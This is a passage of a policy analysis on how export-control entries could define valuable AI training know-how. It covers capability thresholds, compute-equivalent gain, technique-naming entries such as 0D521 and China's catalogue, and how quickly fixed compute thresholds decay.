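In a test report, "can do" has at least two meanings, succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, or what it achieves on a good attempt, and so hide how often it fails. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants, and sampled several answers to each. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

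The gap is wider for a harder task. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.5^4) and a 6 per cent chance of succeeding every time (0.5^4). With a 50 per cent threshold, the entry would cover the model on the first measure but not on the second.

For export control, the ceiling is usually the better choice because a hacker can try again until something works, whereas Kelly and colleagues are concerned with ordinary users who need the right answer every time. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt does the attacker harm, for example by alerting the defenders or wasting a rare chemical. A drafter would have to choose between ceiling and reliability separately for each danger.

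The tests also become too easy as models improve. FrontierMath is a set of 350 original mathematics problems written by experts. Many of them might take human specialists hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 2 per cent when 2025 began, or 24 per cent with OpenAI's o3 model, and at 40.7 per cent by the end of the year. By September 2026 it was 94 per cent, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts.

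An entry written in early 2025 for models that solve half of FrontierMath would have covered no models for a year. By the following September, the best models would have been far past the threshold, and the 6 per cent of problems still unsolved would have done little to distinguish them. BIS could not have fixed this by consulting forecasters. Even AISI, which designs such tests, had expected the cybersecurity test Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

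Measurements become imprecise as models approach the limit of what a test can measure. The research group METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, counted in hours of work for a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If an entry covered models that could complete 24-hour tasks, nobody could have established whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed a licence.

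### What a capability entry would do for know-how

For training methods, one clear advantage of a capability threshold over a compute threshold is that it removes the compute-saving paradox. If BIS listed models that can break into a hardened network unaided, the list would cover a model built with the sample recipe, however little compute it took.

The sample recipe would still not be "required" on the narrow reading, because a laboratory could reach the same capability with ordinary methods and more compute. A method for training a model specifically to chain software flaws together might qualify. The wide reading would again cover the recipe along with almost everything else the laboratory used. A capability entry therefore describes dangerous models better than 4E091 did, but it doesn't separate valuable training methods from routine ones, which requires measuring the methods themselves.

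### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues needed such a measurement because the techniques in their review improved different things. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are not the same achievement. They converted each improvement into the training compute that would have had the same effect, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C*, without the technique, and measure its performance.
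2. Train a model with the same compute and the technique, and measure again.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute needed to reach the second result without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

The sample recipe, which needs a third of the usual compute, has a gain of 3. A useless technique has a gain of 1.

Some of their figures, which describe models of 2023 and earlier, were very large.

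| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1 per cent | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and having a trained checker choose one | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05 per cent | 200 times |
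| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10 per cent | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31 per cent | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues worked from results in other papers rather than running their own experiments. They could often calculate only a lower limit, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A more recent estimate, from 2025, puts the step from conventional to reasoning models at about 10. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and add that the gain comes with much higher inference costs.

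### A draft entry

A drafter could turn the measure into an entry in one sentence:

> Unpublished "technology" for a method of training or running an artificial intelligence model, where the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 or more.

This entry has several advantages. It supplies the number that RAND's phrase "materially improve" lacks. At the rate of progress that RAND cites, a gain of 2 equals about eight months of work by the whole field. The entry describes no technique, so a foreign laboratory would learn nothing from reading it. It covers the sample recipe whether it is shared as code, in a memo or in conversation, and it doesn't require a listed model as a parent item. The more compute a method saves, the more clearly the entry covers it, whereas a threshold that counts operations has the opposite effect.

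It fails in other ways, and most of them come from treating the gain as a fixed property of the method.

### The gain changes with scale

Gundlach and colleagues replaced the single number with a function, *f(C)*, whose value may vary with the amount of compute, *C*. A new method using *C* / *f(C)* compute matches the old method using *C*. To test whether *f* varies, they trained small language models, of up to 29 million weights, with the transformer and with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one fragment at a time.

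The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy and 29 at a better one. At the compute budgets of 2017 it was about 77. For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the researchers estimated that switching to an early form of transformer gave a gain of 352. These are extrapolations from tiny models and depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM. The exact figure wouldn't matter for a control list with a threshold of 2, however, because the transformer exceeds that threshold at every scale.

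A 2022 discovery would have caused more trouble. In 2020, a paper by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers on how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues then showed that the two should grow in equal proportion, a finding known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well at the small scales Kaplan tested, but the newer one has a gain of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. They assume that developers followed the older rule, which is uncertain for many models.

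If the Chinchilla rule had been a secret, a laboratory that measured it on small models would have found a gain factor close to 1 and concluded that it needed no licence, while a laboratory with a large cluster would have found a gain above the threshold.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted models to historical data and found that changes in scaling behaviour had a negligible effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress has favoured large scales, and so rejects a single constant multiplier as the wrong model. Gundlach and colleagues' results fall in between. Most of the changes they tested had about the same gain at each scale, but the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains grew with scale, accounted for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured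 logarithmically. A test on small models would therefore measure ordinary improvements fairly accurately but might badly underrate the few that matter most.

### The gain depends on the comparison

Someone also has to choose the old method used for comparison, and that choice can greatly change the measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts routing has a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary transformer, exactly the draft entry's threshold. When they compare the same models with the LSTM as budgets rise, the gain is far larger and grows by about 63 per cent a year.

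The obvious baseline for an entry is the best published method, similar to the floor in 4E091. This treats all exporters alike but does not measure how much a particular recipient would gain. A foreign laboratory that has already discovered something similar to the sample recipe might save only a tenth of its compute by adding the rest of the recipe. If BIS instead used each laboratory's own previous method, a company that had improved in many small steps might never have a method with a gain of 2, while a company that had fallen behind and caught up in one jump would need a licence for the same knowledge.

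A baseline is also easy to manipulate. Methods perform well only with suitable settings, and a few weeks of tuning can greatly improve an old method's results. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser, was much worse for transformers than the popular Adam optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a small difference once the settings were right. An exporter who wanted a score of 1.9 instead of 2.1 could get it by tuning the baseline, without doing anything dishonest.

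### Small parts and combined gains

The simplest way to avoid the draft entry is to split a method into parts. Suppose the sample recipe's data schedule and optimiser settings each have a gain of 1.8 when used alone. The laboratory could send a separate memo on each without needing a licence, and the recipient would combine them for a gain of 3.

Progress comes in small parts even when no one is trying to evade the controls. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to activation functions, positional encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, all standard components of a training method, and each change had a gain below 2. A threshold of 1.2 would cover more of them, but it would also cover a good share of what any competent team finds in a year.

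BIS could add a note telling exporters to combine the gains of everything they send to one recipient. But they could not just multiply the figures. Multiplying the gains of the sample recipe's two halves gives 3.24, but the whole recipe has a gain of 3. The discrepancy was much larger in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but all the changes together gave 7.9, apparently because several of them fixed overlapping weaknesses.

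Multiplying the gains would therefore put harmless bundles on the list. Four tweaks with gains of 1.2 each multiply to 2.07, but their true combined gain might be 1.7. The exporter would have to test the combination to find out, and ten small methods can form 1,023 combinations. A note on combined gains would also need a time limit, because almost any laboratory would pass a total of 2 over several years of ordinary cooperation with a foreign partner.

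### What the score misses and what it catches

Some valuable knowledge produces no gain. The 39 failed data schedules would each score about 1 or less, no matter how much searching they would save a rival. Gundlach and colleagues list other kinds of progress that a count of training operations leaves out. Some methods keep training runs stable. Flash Attention, which reorganises calculations on the chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Techniques for spreading a model over many chips make very large runs possible. A foreign laboratory with plenty of chips but little experience might want these methods more than the sample recipe.

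The entry would also cover a lot of harmless work, because a gain is always measured on a particular benchmark. In Davidson and colleagues' table, teaching a model to use a calculator and a search engine has a gain of over 20, and teaching it to follow instructions has a gain of over 3,900. A company that sells a chatbot for phone bills could easily find an unpublished trick that improves its answers as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute would. The same trick might have a gain of 1, meaning no improvement, on any test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

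BIS could require a gain on an average of many benchmarks, which would exclude the phone-bill trick and still cover the sample recipe. But the average would miss a method that improved only a model's knowledge of pathogens. To catch it, BIS would need separate benchmarks for dangerous abilities, which would have the same problems with conditions, ceilings and worn-out tests as a capability threshold. The entry would also need a limit on inference costs, because otherwise a method that makes a model 200 times more expensive to run would count the same as one that adds no cost.

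### The measurement it would need

Even so, compute-equivalent gain comes closer to RAND's idea of an algorithmic insight than training compute or model capability does. It applies to the method, rises with the method's value, and puts the sample recipe well above most of the small changes that laboratories make every month. However, there is no agreed way to measure it.

To measure the recipe's gain directly at full scale, the laboratory would have to carry out both the ordinary run of 10^26 operations that the recipe was meant to replace and the run with the recipe. Together they would occupy 30,000 chips for about 129 days. A practical test would use smaller runs, say at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, each with a matching run that used the recipe. That comes to about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 43 days on 1,000 chips, before any tuning. The tester would plot the gain at each size and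 check whether it was steady or rising. A rising gain would count as grounds for control even if it hadn't yet reached 2, since the Chinchilla rule would have shown the same pattern.

BIS would have to publish the rest of the procedure: the baseline method and its settings, the benchmarks, the permitted inference compute, and a rule for results whose margin of error includes 2. Publishing these would not disclose anyone's secrets, but a government laboratory would have to run the tests, or at least repeat some of them, because an exporter controls too many of the choices. The laboratory would then hold many of the industry's most valuable unpublished methods, making it an attractive target for the intelligence services the control was meant to thwart.

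Such a procedure could work for a method that a company has written down and plans to license to a foreign partner. The company would apply for a classification and get an answer some months later. But an engineer who wants to discuss a promising new idea with a foreign colleague the same day has no gain to report and no way to estimate one.

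## Definitions that name techniques

Engineers can usually say what kind of method they have, even when they can't measure its gain. If a control list named techniques, they could check it before discussing a method, without test runs or benchmarks. Governments have already written such entries for AI and related computing. Some are little more than a name, while others add so many conditions that they describe almost a single product.

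### "Neural computers"

The US list has long included neural computers, a term that sounds like modern AI. In 2008, entry 4A004 in *Category 4*, the computer section, covered systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, with no minimum speed. The entry before it, 4A003, covered digital computers above 0.75 weighted teraflops, a measure of arithmetic speed. An exporter of small devices under 4A004 could use an exception for shipments worth up to $5,000.

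The legal definition of a neural computer is narrower than the name suggests. The BIS glossary defines it by its "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between its components in response to earlier data, so the machine itself has to change its connections. An Nvidia A100 doesn't. It multiplies numbers that a program has stored in memory, and the neural network exists only in the program. Experimental chips such as Intel's Loihi, which adjusts the strength of connections on the chip, come much closer to meeting the definition. The entry therefore didn't cover the machines that train almost all of today's neural networks, and BIS had to write 3A090 to control them.

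"Systolic array" has the opposite problem, because engineers now use the term in a different sense from the glossary's. To a chip designer, it is a grid of simple processors that pass results to their neighbours, and Google built its AI chips around one. The glossary defines it as a computer whose user can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. An engineer who read the entry without the glossary would probably think it covered Google's chips.

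Entry 4A004 lists neural computers, and 4E001.a controls related know-how, so a secret method for building a neural computer can need a licence. This link doesn't cover the sample recipe, which improves a model that runs on ordinary chips.

The heading of another entry in the 2008 text, 4D993, includes software "allowing the automatic generation of 'source codes'", which describes any AI coding assistant. The paragraph underneath limits this to code generated from data that certain listed sensors acquire on line. That qualification excludes an assistant that writes a program from a typed request, though the drafters can hardly have had such assistants in mind.

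### The 2020 entry for image-analysis software

In November 2018, BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. Its list of candidates divided AI into 11 areas, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing. Together, the 11 areas covered most of a typical university degree in machine learning.

The AI entry that BIS published in January 2020 was far narrower. Entry 0D521 covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images and point clouds, which are sets of measured points in space. A convolutional network finds objects by passing small pattern detectors across an image. To fall under the entry, the software also had to do all of the following:

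1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects in the images, to produce examples of what the network should and should not find;
2. adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on the examples;
4. use the trained network to find objects in new images by matching their rotational patterns with those of the examples.

A vendor could compare its product with these conditions in an afternoon. The entry clearly excluded a program that looked for tumours in hospital scans, and it excluded nearly all other AI research. BIS required a licence for every destination except Canada, a requirement that would have been intolerable in a broader entry.

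But each condition also gave developers a way to avoid the control. A program that read the positions of objects from a text file, with no graphical interface, would not meet the first condition. One that showed the network many rotated copies of each example, instead of turning every example to face the same way, would arguably not meet the second. Naming convolutional networks soon limited the entry too. In October 2020, Google researchers published the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them using attention, the mechanism behind language models. Software that trained a pure vision transformer would have been outside the entry, even if it found the same vehicles in the same photographs.

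The entry also covered only software. BIS did not create a matching technology entry, 0E521, so an engineer who only explained the method to a foreign colleague was not exporting a listed item.

BIS used the 0D521 number because it was a temporary classification. The series lets BIS control an item quickly while it seeks agreement from partner governments. A listing lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has proposed a multilateral control. BIS extended this entry in January 2021 and January 2022. Any extension beyond three years requires the BIS under secretary to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy. Without an extension or a new entry, the software becomes EAR99.

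### China's catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology maintain a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). In August 2020, they added speech synthesis, voice-controlled interfaces, automated marking of examination papers and personalised recommendation based on data analysis to the restricted part.

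Under many of these names, the catalogue gives "control points", short lists of the techniques that concern the ministries. The control points for examination marking include recognising handwriting in photographs and correcting essays in Chinese and English. For recommendation, they include learning a user's preferences from large amounts of data, modelling the content, matching content to preferences, and the large-scale real-time computing that supports this.

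Control points have nearly the opposite effect to the conditions in 0D521, although they look similar. Software had to meet every condition to fall under the American entry, whereas each Chinese control point is an example, and the list usually ends with a word meaning "and so on". A developer therefore can't avoid control by leaving out one technique. The developer also can't be sure that a new technique is outside the catalogue, because the control points set no measurements and the list is open.

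This wording suits a government that wants to decide case by case. It gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm without officials having to describe that algorithm. But a small Chinese company with a new way to mark spelling tests has to ask an official whether the wording covers it, or risk breaking the rules. The wording would work less well in the United States, where exporters usually classify their own products and can face penalties for mistakes.

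The ministries' July 2025 revision made the catalogue more specific in other fields, adding technology for making battery cathodes, but left the AI items unchanged. A cathode material has a chemical formula and measurable properties, so drafters can define it more precisely than "preference learning".

### A ban on the whole field

A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, S. 321, was broader still. It would have prohibited exporting AI technology and intellectual property to China, importing them from China, and much joint research. Much of the public debate was about whether an American who downloaded DeepSeek's free model would be importing Chinese AI.

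The advantage of so broad a name is that it covers everything important about a training method. The sample recipe counts as AI technology in any form, and so does a memo about the 39 data schedules that failed. Nobody has to show that either is "required" for a listed model or saves a certain amount of compute.

US law defines "artificial intelligence" very broadly. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines it as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. That includes programs that forecast rainfall, estimate how long a patient will stay in hospital, or sort photographs of diseased rice plants. If researchers in Iowa and Nanjing wanted to build the rice program together, a ban using this definition would treat their work the same way as the most advanced training methods.

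Congress wrote the 2020 definition for a law that coordinates research funding, where a broad term does little harm. An agency that misjudges whether a rice project is AI may put it in the wrong budget, but misclassifying a spreadsheet as AI under an export ban could make it illegal to share.

### Distillation

Distillation seems much better suited to a named control because it is a specific technique whose name already has an accepted meaning. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defines knowledge distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

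Each part of this definition excludes something a developer might want to do. Supervised learning means training on examples paired with correct answers, such as questions with the larger model's replies. If the smaller model writes its own replies and the larger one only grades them, the developer is using reinforcement learning instead. A student model of the same size as its teacher isn't "smaller". One that matches its teacher at writing software but can't discuss history might not have "similar capabilities", even though the developer may have wanted it only to write software.

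If a drafter removed these limits and defined distillation as training any model on another model's output, the definition would cover much ordinary work. Developers use models to translate training data, remove personal details from it and label which documents are worth keeping. Web pages now contain so much text written by AI that almost any new language model is trained partly on the output of older ones.

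Distillation is also hard to distinguish from normal use while it is happening. Suppose an insurance company sends a million customer letters to an online model and saves the summaries. The company is an ordinary customer if it only files the summaries, but it is distilling if it trains its own model on them a year later. The requests could be identical either way, so the model's provider can't tell the difference from the requests alone.

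Providers have partly solved this problem by contract. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit customers from using its output to develop competing models. A law could use evidence such as false names, large numbers of linked accounts, or questions that systematically cover everything a model can do to identify someone who is copying a model without permission. This evidence is less useful for export control because it concerns the customer's conduct, and an engineer can explain to a foreign laboratory how to choose good questions for the teacher model without having an account.

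### The exception for recommender systems

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security used the name of an AI application, "commercial recommender systems", to define an exemption from its new control on chips for data centres that serve companies from China and certain other places. The bureau gave the systems that online retailers and social media companies use as examples, and explained that "these functions do not pose the same national security threat".

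China restricts exports of recommendation technology, while the United States exempts it from this control. The two positions may be consistent, because China is protecting a technique its companies are good at and BIS is deciding which uses of American chips are dangerous. But the comparison shows that a government can't tell how sensitive a technique is from its name and has to decide that separately.

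BIS's reason is also debatable. The same rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats from advanced AI. Social media recommender systems decide which posts people see, so a government that wanted to spread disinformation would have an obvious use for one.

Recommender systems have become technically hard to distinguish from other large models. A modern recommender can predict a user's next action from a series of clicks and purchases, much as a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Meta researchers reported in 2024 that they had built recommenders with up to 1.5 trillion weights, using an architecture related to the transformer. As with language models, quality improved predictably as they increased training compute. An inspector who saw only the chips, the power use and the architecture type could easily mistake a recommender's training run for a language model's.

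The data and the output are better evidence. A model that trains only on purchase records and produces a ranked list of shoes is clearly a recommender. A shopping assistant is harder to classify if it answers questions in ordinary language, compares products and then suggests a pair of shoes. Its developer may have started with a general language model, in which case most of the training would have had nothing to do with shopping.

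Suppose a data centre supplies a Chinese company with 4,000 A100 chips, with a combined processing performance of about 20 million. That is above the limit of 12 million that Morrison Foerster describe. If the company uses half the chips to rank videos and exempt work doesn't count towards the total, only about 10 million remains and the data centre is under the limit. The company could switch the other half to training a language model overnight without changing the hardware. A definition that exempts "recommender" work therefore has to be paired with records of what the chips are doing, because the same equipment can do both jobs.

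An exception like this would be even weaker for training know-how, because a method shared for use in a recommender can be used for other purposes at the same time, while chips that are ranking videos cannot.

### Reasoning models, autumn 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to use a "chain of thought", a written series of intermediate steps. It kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

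A US official who wanted to stop the method from spreading that autumn would have needed a name for it. The safest name came from OpenAI's announcement, and an entry could have covered unpublished technology for "training language models by reinforcement learning to reason in steps". To narrow the entry, the official might have looked at OpenAI's earlier research. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, described using 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions to train a second model to grade each step. That model picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on something similar, perhaps combined with a search through many possible next steps.

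DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out. The accompanying paper described a simpler method. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right layout. DeepSeek then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

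advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone grading the individual steps. On problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training.

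DeepSeek had also tried grading individual steps and searching through possible next steps, and listed both as unsuccessful attempts. Three possible entries from autumn 2024 would have given very different results.

| Technique named in the entry | Covers the R1-Zero method? | What a foreign laboratory would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to reason in steps | Yes | Almost nothing, because OpenAI had announced it |
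| The same, using a second model that grades each step | No | A direction that DeepSeek tried and gave up |
| The same, using a program that checks final answers | Yes | The central idea of the method |

The first entry would have been the best of the three, but it would have covered unpublished work by many university groups trying to make models better at mathematics or programming. If the official had written it in June 2024, before OpenAI's announcement, the entry would also have revealed to every rival what the company was working on.

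An official can easily make the mistake in the second entry by relying on published research to describe a secret method. The entry would have looked precise and technically informed but missed the method that worked for DeepSeek. The third entry would have covered that method only by explaining it, and an experienced team that already had a strong pretrained model could have started work from that one line.

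These entries could only have restricted transfers of technology subject to US rules, such as an OpenAI engineer's advice to a foreign laboratory. They would not have stopped DeepSeek from doing its own research in China. DeepSeek had published the group-comparison technique in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared.

Once DeepSeek published its paper, the basic method was outside the export regulations for everyone. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing the effect in a simple number game for less than $30 in computing costs. The first entry would still have covered a laboratory's unpublished improvements, such as its choice of problems or its way of keeping long runs stable. But the technique's name would no longer have distinguished those valuable improvements from the published method. An engineer would have had to compare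 the laboratory's method with DeepSeek's paper to work out what was still secret before answering a foreign colleague's question about reinforcement learning.

The R1 paper showed another way to pass on the ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 selected examples, many of them reasoning written with the help of R1's training process. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the competition problems, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent. Fine-tuning on examples isn't reinforcement learning, so none of the three entries, read literally, would have covered it.

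### Naming the sample recipe

The sample recipe changes the mixture of training data in stages and lowers the learning rate whenever the mixture changes. A Chinese-style entry for "large-model training technology, including data selection, optimiser settings and so on" would cover the recipe without revealing anything about it. The entry would also cover the private duplicate-removal program and nearly everything else a machine-learning company keeps secret.

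The research literature has a more specific name, "curriculum learning", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used in 2009 for training that starts with easy examples and moves to harder ones. An entry with that name would reveal little, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover the recipe, because computer code isn't just a harder kind of web page. Part of the recipe also resembles published practice. Meta reported in 2024 that it had added high-quality mathematics and code near the end of training for its Llama 3 models while reducing the learning rate. This greatly improved an 8-billion-weight model's results on school mathematics but made a negligible difference to the largest model's.

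An exporter can recognise a technique by name only if people in the field already use that name, and by then the general idea is usually public. The sample recipe is valuable because of the particular connection between its data stages and its learning rate. That connection has no common name, so the drafter would have to describe it in the entry.

A description in the style of 0D521 might cover only methods that increase the share of mathematics and code in stages, save the most carefully filtered documents for the last tenth of training, and lower the learning rate at each change. This would exclude almost all other work, but it would also publish the recipe except for its 40 values, which a competent team could search for.

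It would be easy to avoid as well. A laboratory could save the filtered documents for the last eighth of the run, or lower the learning rate slightly after each change. It could even stop changing the data mixture. Suppose one stage of the recipe uses 70 per cent web pages and 30 per cent mathematics. The average adjustment to the model's weights is then:

0.7 × (adjustment from web pages) + 0.3 × (adjustment from mathematics)

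The laboratory could instead use equal amounts of both throughout the run and, during that stage, multiply the errors on web pages by 1.4 and those on mathematics by 0.6. Half of 1.4 is 0.7 and half of 0.6 is 0.3, so the average adjustment is the same. The results might differ a little because individual steps would vary more. The data would never change order or proportion, so an entry that named "staged data mixtures" would not cover this version unless BIS had anticipated it. Entry 3E905 avoids this problem because whether a gate encircles the channel doesn't depend on what the manufacturer calls its process.

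A definition could limit disclosure by naming a class of techniques and excluding the well-known ones, as the 2008 list did for computers. Paragraph 4A003.a in *Category 4* covered computers designed for "fault tolerance", the ability to keep working when a part fails. A note then excluded four common ways of achieving it, including error-correcting memory and a standby processor that takes over from a failed one. BIS could similarly name "methods of selecting, ordering or weighting training data" and exclude well-known methods such as random shuffling, easy-to-hard ordering and adding better data at the end. Every excluded method would already be public, so the list would reveal little about the recipe.

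Such an entry would cover both the original recipe and the version that multiplies errors. Because it sets no performance test, it could also cover the 39 failed schedules, which entries based on compute or gain would miss. But it would also cover every other unpublished data method, including those that make a model worse. A laboratory's data team works on such methods all day, so its foreign members could need a licence to discuss almost any experiment with their colleagues.

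## How fast a definition goes out of date, and how lists are updated

A control-list entry stays the same until a government amends it, while training methods and computing budgets keep changing. If an entry contains a number, simple arithmetic shows how quickly it goes out of date.

### The decay of a fixed threshold

Suppose BIS sets a threshold of *T* operations because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. If better methods halve the compute needed for that ability every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer needs only this many operations:

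T × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a control applies at a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. After two years, matching the performance of a model trained at the threshold would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the compute that triggers the control.

A regulator who wants to keep the threshold accurate to within a factor of two has to revise it every *h* months, where *h* is the halving time. A tenfold error takes about 3.3 halving times to build up, which is 27 months if *h* is eight but only a year if *h* is 3.6. Published estimates of *h* fall on both sides of that range.

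### Measured rates of progress

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known relationship between a model's error, its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

The other letters are constants. Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that better methods make each weight and each token more effective every year, as if *N* and *D* were growing exponentially, and fitted the two growth rates to the models' recorded scores. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so adding the two rates gives the rate for compute. The team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, a model trained with compute at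 a 10^26 threshold could be matched two years later with between 2.5 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25.

This estimate covers only the period before reasoning models appeared, and it leaves out post-training. It also falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledges an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the estimate may overstate the rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

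Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments compared the transformer with older designs, reconstructed progress of about 2.1-fold a year over the same period, so the compute needed for a given performance halved every 11 months. That rate applies to developers who kept increasing their compute. At a fixed budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, or one halving roughly every two and a half years. A threshold for the largest models would therefore go out of date faster than one for small models. Elapsed time may also be the wrong basis for adjusting a threshold, because if much of the gain comes from using the same few methods at larger scale, a country that can't buy more chips benefits less each year than the formula implies.

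The slowest recent estimate comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Researchers trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. At that size, newer data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest data and recipe together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. The experiment was tiny by industry standards and excluded synthetic data and post-training, so the rate is probably too low for the best laboratories.

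The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other extreme. It measures how quickly later developers match a level of ability that someone else has already reached. For each level, it draws a line through the models that successively set a new record for using the least training compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement falls 60-fold. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

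That is a good objection to using the 60-fold figure to measure scientific progress, but it matters less for setting a threshold. If officials base the threshold on a wasteful model, efficient models with the same ability will soon fall below it, whether or not anyone has discovered anything new.

Ho's personal best guess for all training, including post-training, is a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate has the same scope as an entry like 4E091, which counted operations in post-training as well as pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, also found faster progress than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent.

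| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Halving time | Compute needed in two years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pretraining runs, public methods and data | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, with growing budgets | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 |
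| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The values in the last column vary more than a thousandfold. A drafter would do best to plan for a halving time between four months and a year, since the slowest estimate omits post-training and the fastest rests on a few unusual models. Long extrapolations are especially doubtful. Ho points out that a 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, from six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different.

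The halving time may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems doing more of the research that improves AI, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments and training. Still, the result is a reason not to write a single rate of decay into law for ten years.

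### The price of reaching a score

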